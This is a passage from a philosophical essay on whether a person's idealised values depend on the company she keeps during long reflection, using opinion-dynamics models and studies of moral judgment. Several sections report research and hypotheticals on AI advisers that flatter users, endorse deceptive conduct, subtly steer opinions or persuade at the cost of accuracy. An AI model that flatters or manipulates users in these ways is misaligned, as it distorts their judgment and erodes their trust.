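He also worries that an adviser might wrongly think it knows the reflector's values better than she does, and subtly pressure her. Suppose it predicts that she will eventually give animals a lot of weight, and starts recommending books that it expects her to like once she holds that view. She reads them and comes to agree with them. The prediction then looks correct, although the adviser helped to make it come true.

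Even clumsy systems can influence people in this way. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 participants to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 and set up to favour one side. Those participants were more likely to argue for that side, and their opinions in a later survey had moved towards it too.

Another 2023 study, by Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl, found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The researchers showed 767 participants one of its answers before asking for their own judgement. The participants tended to follow the advice, even when they knew that it came from a chatbot. About 80% said that they would have reached the same judgement without the advice, so many of them seem to have underestimated its influence.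 This makes the influence a good candidate for a distortion under the working definition.

The reflector could ask other AI systems for a second opinion, but they may make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were especially similar among the more accurate models, even those from different companies. A panel of excellent AI advisers might therefore give the reflector opinions more like those of copies than those of strangers.

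### Flattery, companionship and persuasion

An AI adviser can also be biased toward agreeing with whoever is talking to it. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating somebody.

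The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants imagined being in a conflict and read either a flattering or a more critical response. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Flattery made participants more certain that they were right. It also made them less willing to repair the relationship, by about 28% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones. Yet participants rated the flattering responses as better and trusted the flattering AI more.

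These participants were considering apologies rather than ethical theories, but a reflector could easily have a similar experience. After a quarrel with a housemate about hens, she might consult the adviser, feel reassured and never reconsider the housemate's objection. If she could choose among several advisers, she might well keep the one that flattered her.

The evidence on whether AI company relieves loneliness is mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short term. In a 2024 study by Yidan Yin and colleagues, messages written by an AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans. The effect was weaker when people knew that an AI had written the messages, and the reflector would know from the beginning that her adviser was an AI.

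In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported results for 981 people in a larger, four-week trial. Participants had agreed to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end, but they also socialised less with other people. Voice seemed to help with loneliness at first, but its advantage shrank among heavy users.

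People who spent longer with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. They chose how long to use it, so this may be because lonely people used it more, not because the chatbot made them lonely. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the average improvement might have happened anyway. In the retreat, the pause has already separated a solitary reflector from her friends, so an AI adviser couldn't draw her away from them, but the adviser might make her less inclined to bring anyone else in.

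Persuasion is probably a greater danger, because it may increase as AI systems become more capable. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models, including GPT-4o. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In a June 2026 paper, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

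The models in these experiments were products or research systems, and some had instructions to persuade. The lakeside adviser is well-meaning by stipulation, so it wouldn't lie to the reflector or flatter her to keep her as a customer. But it would know far more than any debater, and it could change her views a lot by choosing which true things to mention.

Copies would be useful for testing an adviser's influence, even though they give poor second opinions. The reflector could make two copies and have the adviser present the same facts about hens to both, arranged to favour the farmers for one and the hens for the other. Because the copies began with the same opinions, any large difference between their conclusions would probably come from the presentation. She would have to live with both copies afterwards and would not know which to believe, but she would learn how much power the adviser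 had over her.

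## What follows if the outcome depends on the company

Suppose the reflector makes four copies of herself and sends them to four identical mansions. One copy lives alone, one with old friends, one with strangers and one with critics who disagree with her about almost everything. After twenty years, each reports how much a hen's suffering should count, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as the same suffering in a human). The solitary copy says 0.1, the one with friends 0.2, the one with strangers 0.3 and the one with critics 0.8. The AI adviser then asks the reflector which number to use.

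Each of the four numbers could arguably count as her idealised value, so the answer an idealising subjectivist would like to give, "whichever one is her idealised value", doesn't pick one out. One can argue that none of them is uniquely hers, because the values a reflector reaches vary with who is present, and no choice of company is neutral, including having none. If there are no moral facts, nothing independent of her own attitudes makes one choice the right one. Her idealised values are therefore at least partly under-defined.

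The word "partly" matters because Gloor treats under-definedness as a matter of degree in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, and the four copies might agree about nearly everything except hens. The argument also has a gap, since its conclusion follows only if the reflector's own attitudes leave the choice of company open. Even if nothing outside those attitudes determines the right company, the attitudes themselves might. If she has always believed that people should test their opinions against their harshest critics, perhaps 0.8 really is her answer.

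### Why a small influence need not stay small

If a reflector's housemates moved her opinion 1% of the way towards theirs each week, she would agree with them almost completely within ten years. This is a simple case of a model proposed by the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974, which represents each person's opinion as a number. In every round, each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's, using fixed weights.

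Suppose the reflector starts at 0.2 and lives with one companion, who is at 0.8 and never changes his mind. She gives his opinion a weight of 1% and her own current opinion 99%. After one round she is at

0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.206

This is a tiny change, but in the next round she starts from 0.206, and her original opinion no longer has any weight of its own. The gap between them was 0.6, and each round leaves 99% of whatever remains. After *t* rounds her opinion is

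0.8 − 0.6 × 0.99ᵗ

She reaches 0.5 after about 69 rounds, which closes half of the gap, and eventually the rest closes too. If she gave him a weight of 10%, she would reach 0.5 in about seven rounds. In this model, how easily she is swayed affects how long she takes but not where she ends up.

The outcome does depend on her companion never changing his opinion. If he gave her opinion a weight of 1% too, they would end up halfway between their starting opinions. But Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, proved that a whole group's opinions can converge on that of a single stubborn member, under weaker assumptions than earlier work had needed.

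Most people don't forget their original opinions so completely. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen therefore changed the model to let people keep giving some weight to their starting views. In *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, Parsegov, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2015) call such people stubborn because they factor those views into every round.

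Suppose the reflector gives 10% of the weight in each round to her starting opinion of 0.2, and divides the other 90% as before. If her current opinion is *x*, her next one is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.99*x* + 0.01 × 0.8) = 0.0272 + 0.891*x*

She stops moving when this equals *x*, which happens at 0.0272 ÷ 0.109, or about 0.25. She covers nine-tenths of the distance to that point within 20 rounds and then stays near it however long her companion keeps talking. If she gave her starting view a weight of only 1%, she would settle at about 0.5. Even a slight attachment to her starting view, if she never gives it up, keeps her from reaching 0.8.

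A conservative reflection strategy works rather like this permanent weight, while an open-minded one is closer to DeGroot's original model, in which her opening view is only a starting point. But the weight protects bad opinions as well as good ones. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) defines stubbornness in the Friedkin-Johnsen model as attachment to the opinion one had when the discussion began. That opinion may have been ignorant, and her companion might have had excellent arguments for 0.8.

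### What the models leave out

The length of a round is arbitrary, so 69 rounds could mean 69 dinners or 69 years. More generally, *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* reports that models of this kind have little empirical support and that most don't make testable predictions. The Friedkin-Johnsen model has a better record than most, because researchers have estimated its weights from real discussions. Parsegov and colleagues use an example reconstructed from an experiment with four people. One participant gave no weight to anyone else's opinion, and the other three each gave his opinion more weight than they gave each other's. So an immovable and influential housemate is at least a realistic possibility.

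Fixed weights are less realistic. The reflector might dismiss someone at 0.8 as a crank but listen to someone at 0.4. Bounded-confidence models allow for this by letting people ignore opinions too far from their own. Her openness could also change as her opinion does. *Discrete-Time Polar Opinion Dynamics with Susceptibility* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2017) uses a jury to motivate a model in which people become harder to influence near one end of the scale and easier to influence near the other. Parsegov and colleagues add that opinions on different subjects depend on one another. For example, if the reflector changes her mind about hens, she may have to reconsider her view of fish.

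A weighted average also can't lie outside the range of the opinions that went into it, so neither model can explain why the like-minded groups in Colorado became more extreme. Both leave out the arguments that people exchange. *Differentiation without Distancing* describes an experiment designed with those arguments in mind. In each session, eight participants received three arguments each about where to build a leisure centre between two imaginary towns. The researchers chose a subject nobody knew anything about so that they could control which arguments each person had.

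Finally, both models leave out thinking, so a person who lives alone never changes her mind and solitude looks neutral. The views of Tesser's participants became more extreme after they thought for a few minutes without talking to anyone.

### Running the same history more than once

Researchers have run experiments on groups that resemble sending copies of one person to four mansions. In these multiple-world experiments, they divide participants into separate "worlds" that start out the same, and each person sees what earlier participants in their world chose before making a choice. If the worlds end up with different favourites, the cause must be social influence and chance, because the options were the same everywhere.

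In some earlier experiments of this type, a worse option that took an early lead kept it, while in others people soon corrected the mistake. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three sets of experiments, on political preferences, matters of fact and matters of taste, and found a condition that explained most of the results.

Suppose that when two options are equally popular, 45% of people choose A and 55% choose B, so B has a 10-point advantage on merit. Suppose also that people are 20 points more likely to choose A when it is slightly ahead than when it is slightly behind, so 55% choose it when it leads and 35% when it trails. Once A gets ahead by luck, most newcomers choose it and it can stay ahead. If this difference were only 5 points, fewer than half of newcomers would choose A even when it was leading, so its narrow lead would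 tend to disappear. In the experiments, a worse option could win permanently if the difference was larger than the better option's advantage on merit, and rarely did otherwise.

These experiments followed crowds of people who each made one choice, so they are weak evidence about how one person changes slowly over twenty years. They do suggest that company is most likely to matter when two views strike the reflector as almost equally good. Her housemates could then easily determine which one she adopts, whereas if she finds one view far more appealing than its rivals, she may return to it whoever she lives with. Her values would then be under-defined mainly on questions she already found close, which is less alarming than if company could give her any values at all.

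Outside the laboratory, Gloor has similarly noticed that the views of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, tend to cluster by place and to reflect what people read first. He therefore suggests an experiment to find out what someone would value if she had met that community in San Francisco rather than Oxford. The clustering is weak evidence for the influence of company, though, because people also move to places where others already agree with them. The experiment with copies would avoid this problem, since the copies wouldn't choose where they went.

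### How often people disagree with themselves

Two copies who both lived alone might still disagree. So if the copy who lived with critics disagrees with the copy who lived alone, the critics may not be the reason. The reflector can't tell how much difference company made until she knows how much her answers vary without it.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save several other people, and to judge them again six to eight days later. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The researchers changed the characters' names the second time to make the stories harder to recognise.

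About half of the answers (49%) changed, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. These reversals were sizeable, averaging about three and a half points. They were least common (8% of answers) in the case of a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs, and most common (20%) in the case of a visitor to a chemical plant who could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one. Just under half of the participants (46%) never reversed an answer.

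Reversals needn't be a problem if people have thought again and found better reasons. To check this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants back for a third round, and 241 gave usable answers. People who had changed an answer once were more likely to change it again, although a change made for good reasons should usually last. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and they made less than a fifth of the changes. This evidence is only suggestive, because people don't always know why they changed their minds. Some answers may also have changed because participants weren't paying much attention.

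The reflector could answer a hundred moral questions after each run. Suppose two solitary copies give opposite answers to 14 of them. The friends have probably made little difference if a solitary copy and a copy with friends give opposite answers to 16, and a large difference if they give opposite answers to 40. The baseline should come from her own solitary runs rather than from a one-week study of quick answers, because twenty years of careful thought could make her answers steadier or let the effects of small accidents build up.

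This is a bigger problem for her than for psychologists who compare groups. When Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues found that confederates had moved people's answers, they were comparing averages, in which many individual reversals cancel out. The reflector could get the same advantage by using more copies. Suppose nine out of ten solitary copies condemn egg farming, but only two out of ten copies who lived with friends do. If company made no difference, a split this lopsided would happen only about once in 180 comparisons. But if all ten copies with company lived with the same six friends, she would have learnt about the effect of those six people, not of friends in general.

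If solitary copies often disagree with one another, her values may be under-defined even without company. Runs could also differ because the copy with critics learnt more about hens. To test this, the copies could record their conclusions, read one another's reports and answer again. If the solitary copy moves to 0.8 once she knows what the critics told the other copy, the original disagreement wasn't about values. If the copies still disagree when they all have the same facts, we have much better evidence that company changes values and not just beliefs.

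### When all the runs agree

Agreement between the runs would reassure the reflector, because it would suggest her answer doesn't depend on who was there, but something else could still have distorted it. All four copies began as the same person, used the same adviser and lived with the outside world paused. If the adviser always describes fish as "stocks" and hens as "animals", every copy may come to care more about hens than fish. If none of them has ever met anyone who objected to eating fish, they may all agree that it is harmless because the question never came up.

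More copies wouldn't help much, for the same reason that agreement among ten copies is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers. She would have to vary whatever the runs have in common, for instance by using advisers with different philosophical methods. But she can't vary the person each run begins with, because she would then learn what someone else values.

Comparing the copies identifies what changed her values, but even when they all agree, she still has to decide whether to accept that influence. If every copy abandons honesty because each household rewarded flattery, she would probably have refused the influence beforehand, so it counts as a distortion under the working definition. She may be perfectly happy, though, if every copy comes to value patience after living with somebody difficult.

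### Whose company, and how to combine the results

The reflector might try to avoid choosing companions by drawing their names at random. This treats everyone in the draw equally, but somebody has to decide whose names go in. Including everyone alive would give most of the places to people from countries she has never visited, which might be good for her but isn't neutral. Even a fair draw would produce different housemates each time, and perhaps different values, so it doesn't guarantee a single answer.

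She could instead run the reflection many times and combine the results. The average of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 is 0.35. The median, which is halfway between the two middle numbers, is only 0.25 because it isn't affected by how far the copy with critics is from the others. If she thinks critics are twice as useful as other company and counts that run twice, the average rises to 0.44. She can't tell from the four reports which method to use.

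The problem gets worse when her opinions are connected. Suppose she takes a majority vote among the three copies who had company. The copy with friends thinks that hens' suffering matters a great deal, but that farmers' livelihoods can justify egg farming anyway. The copy with strangers thinks that egg farming would be wrong if hens' suffering mattered a great deal, but that it doesn't matter that much. The copy with critics thinks that hens' suffering matters a great deal and that egg farming is therefore wrong. Two of the three agree that hens' suffering matters a great deal, and two agree that egg farming is wrong if it does, yet two think egg farming is acceptable. The majority's views are therefore inconsistent, even though each copy's views are consistent. The reflector could have the copies vote only on egg farming, or only on the reasons for and against it, but the two votes would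 give opposite results.

Her own attitudes will sometimes settle these questions. Most people would refuse to live with liars, and many would want at least one companion who disagrees with them. If she has a firm view about how to choose and combine the runs, and would keep it after learning what it leads to, her values are better defined than the argument suggests. But people seldom have firm views about households they might live in for twenty years. Carlsmith suspects that someone's choice of procedure could depend on the weather, what they ate for breakfast or which books they read first. If so, asking her to choose again on another day might just produce a fifth number.

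### Hoping that the runs converge

One response is to hope that the differences will disappear if everyone reflects for long enough. Many moral disagreements depend on factual mistakes or faulty reasoning, and a superintelligent adviser could correct both. The reflector could also start from a huge number of different points. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about the long-term future, suggests that advanced AI might let each person run billions of reflection processes, each simulating millions of years of thought.

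The essay nevertheless gives reasons to doubt that people would converge. It compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot. Whichever way they go, they will still be near one another after ten metres, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles. People may agree now partly because they haven't reflected for long. They also agree about things like health because health is useful for almost any purpose, and this agreement could break down once people can be as healthy as they like and must decide what to do with their health.

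The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. If there is a moral truth they can recognise, or if human nature makes certain views attractive to nearly everyone, they may meet again however far they have wandered. Attachment to their shared starting point would also keep them from drifting too far apart, as it does in the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

People can also converge because of social pressure. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president announced in 1890, after years of pressure from the American government, that he had received a revelation against polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of it, presumably sincerely. If the four copies moved into one house and agreed after a few years, they might have found the best answer or just got used to one another.

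Gloor argues that hoping for convergence can be risky, even if no outcome is better than any other when the runs diverge. Someone who is unsure what to value has little to lose by reflecting further, but someone who already cares deeply about a particular view could lose it. If there is no single answer to find, she would be giving up something that matters to her for whatever her housemates happened to believe.

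### Company that corrects mistakes

A moral realist can deny that the reflector's values are under-defined in any worrying sense. On a realist view, she should choose the company most likely to correct her errors about hens, as she would for a medical question. On Gloor's account, a realist who thinks that moral truth is part of the natural world should expect well-informed, careful reasoners to converge. Persistent disagreement between them would then be some evidence against that kind of realism.

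A realist can get some idea from history of whose company to choose. Forethought points out that societies became less cruel and unfair to many groups because members of those groups argued, protested and went on strike. A reflector who wants to know whether she is wronging anyone should therefore live with people who might have reason to complain about her.

Some of those she might be wronging, such as hens and people who don't exist yet, can't join the discussion to complain. Forethought adds that designers might create digital minds that never object to serving others, even if the arrangement is bad. In the mansion, Nora can explain what she would lose if egg farming stopped, but someone else has to speak for the hens. The reflector would then have to judge how well that person understood the hens, without being able to check with them.

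### Accepting more than one answer

An anti-realist could tolerate some indeterminacy. Carlsmith notes that some people really are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. He also doubts that many of his idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. If nearly all of them reject something, he has good reason not to pursue it, even if they can't agree on what would be best.

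In the hen example, all four copies give some weight to hens' suffering, so they could all condemn hurting a hen for fun. The adviser can act on that without deciding whether the weight should be 0.1 or 0.8. The adviser has less guidance when Nora asks whether she can build another barn. Forethought describes the same difficulty on a much larger scale. People with different values may all want to cure diseases and end poverty first, but later reach a point where one side's ideal future rules out the other's.

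The approach also depends on which runs the reflector includes. If she adds a household of sadists, one copy might come to favour hurting hens for fun, and the copies would no longer all agree. She can require only that most runs agree, but then she must decide how many households of each kind to include. The exact numbers hardly matter, though, for anything she would reject in almost every household she would seriously consider including.

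Gloor thinks there is nothing wrong with having under-defined values if a person understands and accepts that she has them. It becomes a problem if she would have reflected differently had she known. For example, she might avoid forming opinions about anything experts dispute because she assumes there is a correct answer for her to find later. If she discovers that there may not be one, she might wish she had made up her mind sooner.

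### Keeping some convictions

The reflector could decide beforehand to treat certain values as fixed, instead of waiting for the runs to agree. Gloor compares this to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter train for different ideals, and neither has to give up because the other is also fit. Similarly, an anti-realist can care about hens without thinking that every careful reasoner would agree.

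One reader of Gloor's essay asked how this could work, since a persuasive argument might always change your mind later, and closing your mind to such arguments seemed dangerous. Gloor replied that a conviction needn't be so rigid. He described it as little more than being very confident that you won't change your mind, and wanting not to change it in ways you wouldn't endorse. He doubts, for example, that he will ever like beetroot. If he joined a community where eating it was cool and peer pressure eventually made him enjoy it, he wouldn't mind very much, but he would mind if peer pressure changed his moral convictions in the same way.

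The reflector could resolve to keep her view about hens against teasing and flattery but to give it up for a good argument. At dinner, though, she may not be able to tell these influences apart, as when Nora's argument about wild birds sounded convincing because Nora had made it. Gloor thinks people are better prepared to form convictions if they understand the alternatives well enough to state them as their supporters would. That is a sensible test, though someone could pass it and still be holding on to a prejudice. He also warns against forming convictions merely because one believes that a rational person must have precise values.

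### Treating each outcome as advice

Carlsmith prefers to stop treating any idealised self as an authority. He would regard his possible selves as advisers and decide how far to trust each. He mentions a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that the friend could refuse to follow such a self, even if every reasonable procedure led to it, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to.

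On this view, the reflector makes a value hers partly by choosing it, so she doesn't have to find out which of the four copies is the real her. She can read all four reports, find an argument she had never considered in the one from the copy with critics, and adopt 0.8 because it moves her. Or she can decide that twenty years of constant criticism would wear anybody down, and choose 0.3.

One fair objection is that this looks arbitrary, since she might as well toss a coin if nothing makes one choice correct. Carlsmith admits he has no complete answer, but he thinks such choices differ from picking one of two identical tins, because the person choosing isn't indifferent. Someone who decides to spend her life protecting animals will care a great deal about the result, even if she could have decided otherwise.

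Her choice may also depend on who is with her when she makes it. She may lean towards 0.2 if she reads the reports beside Nora, and towards 0.8 if she reads them alone after visiting a slaughterhouse. Carlsmith can accept this, since he claims only that no other version of her can make the choice for her, not that it will be free of influence.
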